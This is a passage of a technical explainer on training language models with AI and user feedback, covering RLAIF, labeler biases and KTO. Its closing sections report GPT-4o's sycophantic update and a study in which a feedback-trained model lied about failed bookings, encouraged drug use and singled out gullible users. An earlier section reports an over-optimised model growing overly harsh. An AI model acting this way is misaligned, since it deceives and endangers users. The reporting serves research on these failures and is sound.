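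*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both scores and comparisons for the same pairs of responses and found that the two were inconsistent 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Switching from comparisons to scores may therefore change what the policy learns, as well as how quickly it gets feedback.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues' experiment is useful because it changes little besides the labels. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of three sizes of a Google model, and the labeler was PaLM 2 L, the largest. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, then ran the same reinforcement learning against each. Human raters ranked the resulting responses, with three raters per set.

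The table shows how often the raters preferred one policy's responses to another's. The figures in brackets are estimates of the result if both responses had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| RLAIF with a same-size labeler preferred to SFT | 68% (59%) | – |
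| Direct RLAIF preferred to SFT | 74% (65%) | 66% |

AI and human labels gave statistically indistinguishable results on both tasks. Much of the apparent gain on summaries came from length, since RLAIF and RLHF summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for SFT. Correcting for length cut both methods' win rates over SFT by 12 points, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

In the harmless dialogue task, raters judged 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of SFT's. This was the only one of the three tasks on which RLAIF clearly outperformed RLHF.

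The tie is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences. On held-out summary pairs, they were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy only roughly predicts how good the resulting policy will be.

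Noise in the human labels may also help explain why AI labels matched them. *RLTHF* (2025) took Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data and reversed the 25% of human labels that a model disagreed with. A DPO model trained on the original labels beat its SFT starting point in 51.0% of comparisons, and one trained on the altered labels beat it in 55.7%. On Reddit summaries the difference was smaller, 59.4% against 60.2%. Lee and colleagues used preference data from the same two sources, so their AI labels matched ordinary crowdworker labels rather than careful expert ones.

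*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure used GPT-4's 2023 prices and covered labeling each pair in both orders, with a prompt of 830 tokens and 61 tokens of reasoning. Neither figure included the cost of training annotators or setting up the system. AI labels have become much cheaper since then, so the price gap is now wider.

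### How much of the gain is distillation?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can include labels. A policy may therefore improve after RLAIF simply because it has learned from a better model. The same-size result in the table suggests this isn't the full explanation. When PaLM 2 XS was both policy and labeler, raters still preferred RLAIF to SFT 68% of the time. After the length correction, the figure was 59%, the same as with the much larger labeler, even though the small labeler agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs.

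Direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue is a stricter test because the labeler was exactly the same model as the starting policy, not a stronger one. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time. This is probably because a model can often identify better responses than it typically writes, and training makes such responses more common.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines whether it is better to use a strong model's labels or its answers. Many open models at the time learned from GPT-3.5's answers during SFT and then from GPT-4's labels during preference training, so the second step could look effective merely because it used a stronger model.

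To test this, they trained several base models on the same set of prompts. For RLAIF, they used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO on AI-labelled pairs. After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, DPO with labels from GPT-4 or Claude typically raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But for every base model, SFT alone on the labelling model's own answers matched or beat this RLAIF result. When RLAIF also used those stronger answers for SFT, DPO added little or nothing.

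Sharma and colleagues illustrate why this may happen with a simulation of 100 possible responses. The teacher's typical response ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training improves the student, but the labelled pairs contain few responses as good as the teacher's, so training has few such responses to reinforce. Training the student to copy the teacher's responses works better, despite the teacher's flaws. The result could reverse if the student sometimes wrote better responses than the teacher.

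The base model mattered too. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% after training on pairs containing its own responses, and only slightly higher, 47.6%, on the better pairs containing Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% on its own pairs and 68.5% on Llama's.

These experiments used DPO on a fixed dataset, so they don't show that online reinforcement learning would add as little. The model that supplied the labels also judged the final win rates. This should help RLAIF, which trains on that model's preferences, but it may also help SFT, because a student trained to imitate GPT-4's answers may benefit if GPT-4 favors its own style.

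*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares SFT on a teacher's correct maths answers with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. DPO matched or beat SFT for most of the student models, so negative examples can add something to imitation. DPO failed for Gemma-2-2B, which stayed near its original accuracy, because the teacher's answers were too unlikely under that model. Running SFT first fixed this. The evidence is indirect because the labels recorded whether an answer was correct, and an AI labeler's opinion is less reliable.

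AI feedback can produce gains without a stronger labeler, but a developer who has one should compare RLAIF with SFT on the stronger model's answers. RLAIF may not be cheaper than SFT. Sharma and colleagues point out that labeling a pair means processing two full responses, which can cost more than generating one good answer.

### Position, length and style

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased. Extra labels help more with noise than with bias. If three people each label a pair correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is correct 78% of the time. Asking one AI labeler three times helps much less if it makes the same mistake each time.

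Position bias is the easiest fault to measure. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the mid-sized model for 21% and PaLM 2 XS for 56%. Random guessing would produce this result for half the pairs, but without favouring either position. When PaLM 2 XS repeated a position, it chose the second 99% of the time, while PaLM 2 L chose the first 94% of the time. Averaging over both orders is a good remedy, though it doubles the number of model calls and leaves many of a small labeler's labels close to 0.50.

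Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a bias toward length or style, because neither changes with the order. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of responses that differed in one chosen feature. The models and judges preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. For vague or jargon-filled responses, their preferences differed from people's in more than half of cases. A developer can run the same kind of test on a labeler before using it. Lee and colleagues also suggest adding a term to the training loss that keeps responses to a similar length.

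### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgements of their quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares judges with one another. Eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. All eight, including the two whose answers the panel ranked last, placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

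The size and even the direction of the bias vary between models and tests. On a set of difficult user prompts, *UDA* (2025) found biases from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. Choosing a labeler from a different company may help, but a labeler can also favour other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that several studies have found such preferences, including some that adjusted for answer quality.

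In RLAIF, the AI labeler's preference for one model's style largely cancels out when the policy generated both responses. It matters more in datasets that compare several models, where the labeler may systematically favor responses from the model most like itself. The policy then learns to imitate that model's style, whether or not its answers are better.

### Policies that learn to please the judge

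AI labels don't prevent over-optimisation. When Bai and colleagues trained their constitutional model for too long, it became overly harsh about harmful requests. It also added stock reassurances to most of its replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using many principles instead of one.

A developer won't detect this kind of over-optimisation by using the same judge to evaluate the finished model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore used two judges for their summarisation experiments: Claude Haiku 5.5, which supplied the trusted labels for training, and GPT-6 Luna, which took no part in training. One of their online methods raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as the judge, but with GPT-6 Luna the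 win rate fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%.

### Hidden traits

A judge can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a favourite animal, for instance by telling it that it loved elephants. They then used GRPO to train a small student model to write lists of invented words or numbers, with rewards based on the judge's scores. The student never saw the judge's instructions, and the task's rules excluded the animals' names.

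The researchers compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They tried 48 combinations of model, task and animals, two of which failed an initial check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preferences moved measurably towards its judge's animal. These changes were small, typically altering the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and they often had no visible effect on the student's answers. Further experiments used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these tendencies appeared in the students' answers.

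The judge in the main experiments was a version of the student's base model. Its score was the probability it assigned to the list, whereas an ordinary AI labeler rates quality. Both choices probably make transfer easier. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in the other model family, which is another reason to choose a labeler unrelated to the policy. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) studies the same risk in labels on pairs, using two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B as judge and student.

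### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

The obvious way to combine human and AI labels is to put them in one dataset. When Lee and colleagues did this for summaries, raters preferred the resulting policy to SFT 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but adding AI labels showed no benefit. All the pairs already had human labels, so the AI labels had little to add. Mixing also leaves any systematic error in the AI labels in place, and that error dominates if they greatly outnumber the human ones.

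Xia and colleagues use the trusted labels to estimate the error instead. Their method, debiased DPO, has the AI labeler label the trusted pairs as well, which shows where it goes wrong. The corrected loss is

average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average over the trusted pairs of (loss with the AI label − loss with the trusted label)

If the two labels agree, the pair adds nothing to the correction. If they disagree on the earlier example pair, where the policy favours the better answer by a margin of 0.8, the DPO loss is 0.371 with the trusted label and 1.171 with the AI label. The difference equals the margin, 0.8, and subtracting it lowers the loss when the policy favours the answer with the trusted label. The method also gives more weight to trusted pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones, since the two sets may come from different models.

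The summarisation experiment used a small AI labeler that was deliberately biased towards long summaries. With this bias, it agreed with the trusted labels 63% of the time. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries.

| Share of labels that were trusted | Ordinary DPO, Haiku | Debiased DPO, Haiku | Ordinary DPO, GPT-6 Luna | Debiased DPO, GPT-6 Luna |
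|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |

The correction helped at every level, although the gain at 5% is within the margin of error when GPT-6 Luna is the judge. DPO with only trusted labels scored 81.6% as judged by Haiku and 77.2% as judged by GPT-6 Luna. At 20%, the correction closed a little under a third of the remaining gap to those scores with Haiku as judge and about two-fifths with GPT-6 Luna. The gains were smaller on dialogue, at 2.6 and 1.6 points.

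These results show that the correction works against a known bias, but they are less informative about real human labels. The researchers built the bias into the labeler and used a language model in place of people for both summaries and dialogue. They also trained each policy only once, so the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

People can also label the pairs on which the AI labeler is least reliable. *RLTHF* uses a reward model's scores to find the pairs that are hard to label and sends those to people. The method has trouble when the human labels are wrong, because mislabeled pairs look much like hard ones.

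### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric gives the labeler a list of specific criteria for a prompt, each worth a number of points. For a question about chest pain, it might award 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for explaining the warning signs, and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deduct 4 for recommending a prescription drug. A response that meets only the first two criteria earns 8 of the 10 available points, for a reward of 0.8. If it also recommends a prescription drug, the reward falls to 0.4.

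As in Constitutional AI, people write rules and a model applies them, but a constitution uses the same general principles for every prompt. The specific criteria leave the labeler less room to reward a confident tone or neat formatting. They also make the labeler's mistakes easier to find, since a person can check each criterion separately.

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) combines rubrics with direct RLAIF, using the policy itself as the grader. Rubrics tailored by experts made training significantly more effective, so the approach still depends on human work, though less per response. Rubrics also don't guarantee an impartial grader. *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured models from their own family even when grading against a rubric.

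### Where AI labels are said to help most

The strongest claims for AI labels concern harmlessness. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, AI labels had their largest gain over human labels on harmlessness, which was also the original purpose of Constitutional AI. Developers can often write a rule describing what a model should avoid. They can also change the rule and relabel the data without recruiting people again, which Bai and colleagues gave as one of their reasons for developing Constitutional AI.

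For general instruction-following, Sharma and colleagues found that AI feedback helped most when the base model was strong and the SFT answers came from a weaker model than the labeler. They also expect it to help when the labeled responses vary enough to include some very good ones. A larger labeler isn't always necessary, and *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) argues that on some tasks the most capable models don't give significantly better feedback.

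The case for AI labels is weakest in specialist fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, because reinforcement learning could amplify a labeler's biases there and cause real harm.

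## Training on good-or-bad labels instead of pairs (KTO)

KTO's binary labels can come from clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, from whether a support worker sends or deletes the model's draft, or from whether a program passes its tests. Developers can sometimes build preference pairs from such labels by having the model answer the same prompt several times, but only if some answers are labeled good and others bad. If a model writes eight programs for a hard problem and all eight fail, DPO has no pair to learn from, while KTO can use all eight as bad examples.

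An odd result led Ethayarajh and colleagues to KTO. They ran a simplified, offline version of PPO without a reward model, giving every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama 30B, although it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. Good-or-bad labels therefore seemed to provide enough information if the loss had the right shape, a shape they took from prospect theory.

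### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Prospect theory is the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide under risk. A person may prefer a certain $60 to an 80% chance of $100, although the gamble pays $80 on average. The theory explains such choices with a value function, which measures each outcome z as a gain or loss from a reference point z0, such as the person's current wealth. For the median participant in the 1992 experiments it was

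value = (z − z0)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (z0 − z)^0.88 for a loss

A gain of $200 therefore feels only 1.84 times as good as a gain of $100, and a loss of $100 feels 2.25 times as bad as a gain of $100 feels good.

In KTO, the outcome is a response's implicit reward, and its value depends on how far that reward is above or below a reference point. The value levels off far from that point in either direction, and good and bad examples have separate weights. DPO has some of these features too, but its reference point for the chosen response is the rejected one. KTO instead assumes that people judge a response against everything else the policy might have written.

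KTO leaves out much of prospect theory. It replaces the theory's power curve with a sigmoid because the exponent made training numerically unstable. It ignores the theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, since users never see the probabilities of a model's responses. It also isn't loss-averse by default, because the weights on good and bad examples are both set to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it lists default weights of 1 and 1. Those weights produce equally strong gradients for a good and a bad example at the same distance from the reference point.

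Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function measured in experiments with money almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text. Psychology inspired the shape of the loss, but only experiments can show whether that shape works well. An image-generation study, *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024), provides some support. It adapted KTO to an image model and found that the S-shaped sigmoid, which flattens for both gains and losses, worked better than a function that flattens only for gains or one that flattens only for losses.

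### The loss and its reference point

Write r for the implicit reward of a response, before any multiplication by beta. The KTO loss for one example is

good example: λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β (r − z0) ) ]

bad example: λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β (z0 − r) ) ]

where λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable examples, and z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The table applies this to the running example, with beta at 0.1, z0 at 1 and both weights at 1.

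| | Better answer, labelled good | Worse answer, labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward r | +4 | −4 |
| Distance from z0 in the right direction | 3 | 5 |
| Distance × beta | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid of that | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Loss | 0.426 | 0.378 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so r and z0 are both zero and each loss is 0.5. The calculation never compares the two answers, so they could belong to different prompts, or one could be missing from the dataset.

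The reference point, z0, keeps the policy from lowering the loss on good examples just by changing its replies in general. Suppose the policy had raised the good answer by 4 through a habit that changes its replies to every prompt. The KL divergence would rise too, and at a z0 of 4 the good answer's loss would return to its starting value of 0.5. To lower that loss, the policy has to learn what makes this particular answer good. A higher z0 lowers the loss on bad examples, so the worse answer's loss would fall to 0.310 without any change in its own probability. Training treats z0 as a constant at each step and doesn't try to change it directly.

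Measuring z0 accurately would require sampling new responses from the policy, which is slow and would remove much of the advantage of offline training. KTO instead estimates it from a small batch of existing examples, by matching each prompt with the response that belongs to the next prompt and averaging the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs. If a batch of four gives +3, −1, +2 and 0, the estimate is 1. KTO sets a negative average to zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative. The correctly matched responses would give a worse estimate, since people have often selected them for being especially good or bad, and their implicit rewards are unusually large.

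This estimate is crude, because an answer written for a different prompt is not a typical sample from the policy. It also requires an extra pass through the model. Developers can skip the estimate and set z0 to zero if they have already fine-tuned the model on the good examples and use that SFT model as the reference, because the estimate then soon approaches zero. They need the estimate if they skip SFT or use other data for it.

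*Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, reports unstable rewards and gradients with KTO. It attributes this instability to the way z0 saturates the loss and proposes a variant, KTO-S, that modifies the KL term.

The reference point also makes KTO differ from DPO in more than notation. KTO can give different weights to two pairs of responses to the same prompt, depending on which side of z0 the responses fall. Gaikwad shows that no loss based only on the margin within each pair can reproduce this.

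### Settings

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate matters more than any other setting, and that DPO's settings don't carry over.

| Setting | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2 to 10 times DPO's; for an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.000005 against DPO's usual 0.0000005 |
| Beta, by default | 0.1 |
| Beta, if the model has already trained on the same data | 0.01 to 0.1 |
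| Beta, if the starting model is already strong | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Batch size | 8 to 128, with at least 2 examples processed together so that z0 can be estimated |

KTO needs the higher learning rate because its rewards, measured from the reference point, tend to be small. If the rate is too high, the implicit rewards fall for both good and bad examples, when ideally they should fall only for the bad ones.

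Real feedback rarely has equal numbers of good and bad examples, and the weights correct for this. The number of good examples times their weight should be 1 to 1.5 times the number of bad examples times theirs. With 1,000 good examples and 10,000 bad ones, a developer would leave the weight on bad examples at 1 and set the weight on good ones between 10 and 15.

The rule gives good examples slightly more total influence than bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good output more than they punish bad output, and that a developer trying to prevent toxic replies may want to give bad examples more influence instead. The range comes from trial and error. When they unbalanced a mixture of three human-feedback datasets, a weighted ratio of 4 to 3 worked best, but on UltraFeedback the best ratio was 1 to 1.

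### Tests against DPO

The main experiments covered seven models, from Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters to Llama with 30 billion. Ethayarajh and colleagues split human preference pairs into good and bad examples for KTO and gave DPO the intact pairs. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the responses that SFT would have used as targets. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. This was partly because DPO models that skipped SFT rambled and invented further turns of the conversation. KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

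The claim that KTO matches DPO "from 1B to 30B" is less informative about the small models than about the large ones. In the same test set-up, DPO and the other methods that Ethayarajh and colleagues tried before KTO added almost nothing to SFT at up to 7 billion parameters, so KTO could match DPO at those sizes with almost no gain over SFT.

KTO's best-known scores come from a second experiment, which trained the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), a score for question answering in several languages (TydiQA), and a win rate in open-ended chat judged by GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2). The lower rows show modified versions of KTO.

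| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |
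| KTO with a DPO-like logarithm | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with no saturation at all | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K but 5.3 points lower on TydiQA. General knowledge and coding scores barely changed under any method.

The version in the row with the logarithm uses −log σ in place of 1 − σ, so a badly misjudged example still produces a large gradient, as it does in DPO. This version still learns from single labels, but its scores are close to DPO's on all four tests. Most of KTO's advantage here therefore seems to come from the saturating loss, and little from using unpaired data.

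The GSM8K scores all fall on multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions rather than the full set. With 200 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two models would be about 10 points. KTO's lead over DPO would exceed that margin, but the 4-point loss from fixing z0 at zero would fall within it, so the evidence for the reference point is weaker than the evidence for saturation.

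Splitting pairs might give KTO an advantage, since the data still contains a better answer to the same prompt for each bad example. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by keeping only one answer per prompt. In the Zephyr experiment, this halved the data and lowered KTO's GSM8K score by 3.5 points. They repeated the test with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of volunteers' conversations, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's win rate against the SFT targets was 65.2% with all the answers and 63.1% with one per prompt, compared with 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so KTO did about as well as DPO on far less data, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did better. When people rather than GPT-4 judged the models trained on all the data, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 72.9% for KTO and 62.1% for DPO.

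KTO also outperformed DPO on Llama 7B when it was trained with far fewer good examples. Up to 90% of them were removed, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and the weight on the good ones was raised to 13.3, while DPO was trained on the full set. DPO had gained little at that size, so it was easy to beat, but the result does show that KTO can cope with the kind of imbalance that real feedback often has.

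### Were the baselines tuned equally?

All the methods ran with DPO's default learning rate, and KTO and DPO both used a beta of 0.1. This may have put KTO at a disadvantage, since Ethayarajh and colleagues advise that it needs a higher rate. But DPO was not tuned for UltraFeedback either. They took its settings from the original DPO paper, and its gain of one point over SFT on GSM8K suggests that it may have performed well below its potential.

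KTO's own results show that tuning can greatly affect its scores. Its GSM8K score ranged from 43.0 to 54.0 across different values of beta and of the weight on good examples, a difference nearly as large as the gap between KTO and DPO. Halving the weight on good examples cut its BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5.

The comparison is weakest for ORPO, which was run with only one value of its main setting. It also started from a model that had already been through SFT, although ORPO is meant to replace that stage. The score of 36.5 comes from that one run and is a poor basis for ranking the methods. A later section covers comparisons that train many methods side by side, which are a better guide.

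### When labelers contradict one another

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why KTO might beat DPO on DPO's own kind of data. Suppose 60 out of 100 labelers prefer response A to response B, and these are the only two possible responses. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's odds of A over B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With beta at 0.1, this multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference model makes B more than 58 times as likely as A, DPO's best policy still makes B more likely, even though the majority prefers A. In the running example, the reference model made the worse answer only about 7 times as likely, so a 60% majority would be enough to reverse the order. With beta at 0.5, the multiplier is 2.25, and the worse answer would stay about 3 times as likely as the better one.

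After KTO splits the votes, A has 60 good labels and 40 bad, and B has the reverse. If the two weights are equal and z0 is held fixed during the update, every update raises A relative to B, however strongly the reference model favoured B.

Whether this counts in KTO's favour depends on what the developer wants. DPO's optimum is the compromise defined by the RLHF objective, and a developer who finds it too cautious can lower beta. KTO's push towards A weakens as the majority shrinks, but in the theorem's two-response case it never reverses, so even a 51% majority would eventually lead the model to always produce A. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority like this conflicts with many theories of fairness. The theorem also compares two different things, DPO's final optimum and the direction of KTO's updates, and it assumes only two possible responses, while real prompts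 have far more.

### The examples that KTO ignores

Their other explanation is that mislabelled data has little effect on KTO's training. The strength of the update on an example is proportional to s(1 − s), where s = σ(β(r − z0)). This peaks at 0.25 when the implicit reward r equals the reference point z0, and shrinks towards zero as r moves away from z0 in either direction. In the running example, the two answers are still near the peak, at 0.244 and 0.235.

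Suppose somebody marked an insulting reply as good by mistake. Its updates start at maximum strength, as they do for every example, but the rest of the data teaches the policy to avoid insults, and the reply's implicit reward falls. Once the reward is 50 below the reference point, the strength of the update is 0.0066, less than 3% of the maximum, so the example has almost no further effect on training. In contrast, DPO gives a pair with a scaled margin of −5 a weight of 0.993, which is close to the maximum.

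But a correct but unusual example looks the same. If most labels favour short answers, and a few rightly favour a long and careful one, the policy may learn to be brief and then ignore the exceptions. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower beta and more passes over the data to counter this underfitting. At a beta of 0.01, the example 50 below the reference point would still be at 94% of the peak. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preference pairs contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when the pairs contain a lot of noise and many contradictions.

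Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), a rival to KTO, uses the same kind of data. It treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones, and trains it with the usual cross-entropy loss. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) chooses BCO over KTO partly because BCO's gradients stay informative across examples. Minimising BCO's loss also lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss, even though the data contains no pairs. The drawback is that BCO also keeps fitting the model to mislabelled examples. KTO performed poorly when its loss included a logarithm, which is mild evidence against BCO's approach, but that result comes from a single dataset.

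### Later uses and mixed results

KTO has been used mainly for tasks where each output is labeled on its own. *ToolRec* (2026) uses it to train an assistant on a phone or similar device to recommend queries, and says KTO's main advantage is that it doesn't need pairs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for code, where running a program supplies the label. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to language models that generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time.

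The most detailed recent case is a pair of search agents, which are models that search the web over dozens of steps before answering. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) placed KTO between SFT and a final stage of online reinforcement learning. They labelled a whole search as good if it was complete and the evidence supported the answer. Searches labelled bad included those that gave a wrong answer, timed out, settled on a plausible candidate too early, or continued long after finding enough evidence. They also trained a DPO version on pairs built from the same pool of searches. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

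| Model size | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| 27 billion parameters | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

The order is the same at both sizes, but KTO's gains over SFT are only seven questions for the smaller model and three for the larger, and Chen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. DPO made both models worse, so its pairs or settings may have been poorly suited to it. KTO also raised the share of searches that ran out of time, from 9.5% to 20.0% for the smaller model and from 15.5% to 26.0% for the larger one, even though timeouts were among the bad examples. The online stage fixed this and, for the larger model, added another 9 points of accuracy, six times what KTO had added.

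Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had less success with plain KTO in *MR-ALIGN*, which aimed to make reasoning models answer factual questions more accurately. They labelled examples good when reasoning led the model to a correct answer it otherwise missed, and bad when reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, KTO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 34.1% to 35.5% but lowered that of Qwen3-4B from 29.9% to 29.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, KTO raised accuracy from 2.9% to 8.5%, but SFT reached 10.9%. SFT's lead over KTO was larger on science questions, at 36.1% to 28.5%.

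A single label for a long chain of reasoning doesn't show which steps were sound. Wang and colleagues therefore changed KTO to weight each step according to how typical it was of good or bad examples. Their version beat both plain KTO and SFT on NQ-Open and the science questions for all three models. This suggests that KTO's single label becomes a disadvantage as responses get longer, although Chen and colleagues' searches were also long.

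### User approval as a training signal

The main argument for KTO was that companies could train on the clicks of ordinary users, but Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments hardly test this, because their labels came from splitting preference pairs into good and bad answers. Li and colleagues did much the same for images, counting a picture as good if anyone had ever preferred it to another. Unlike annotators, real users have a stake in the conversation and may reward an answer because it pleases them.

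OpenAI ran into this problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals and doesn't mention KTO, so the episode is evidence about the feedback data, not about KTO itself.

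The checks before release didn't catch the problem. Automated tests looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, unsurprisingly, since one of the measures in such trials is the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

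KTO tolerates noisy labels when the mistakes are scattered and the rest of the data contradicts them. But if most users approve of flattery, the labels will consistently favor it, and KTO will train the policy to flatter.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used KTO to test how far this could go. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a safety-trained model, and had it talk to users simulated by language models. In each round, according to their online summary, they labelled the top sixteenth of conversations by user satisfaction as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model on these conversations with KTO and repeated the process with the updated model.

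Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that their table was reserved even when the booking tool had failed. It encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before an important evening at work. It also told a transplant patient that skipping a dose of medication would probably be fine.

The model could also tell users apart. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, and the model learned to give it to them while treating the others properly. Two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model gave sensible support to the one whose profile suggested independence, but told the one whose profile suggested gullibility that his wife should be more submissive. These profiles made the vulnerable users easy to identify. In follow-up tests with subtler cues, where half of the users were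 vulnerable, the model sometimes found it slightly harder to identify them.

The users were simulated, so the results don't show how often real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a model can learn to give these replies even if only a small minority of users reward them. They attribute the behavior to the feedback rather than to KTO, and a different training method gave similar results in early tests.

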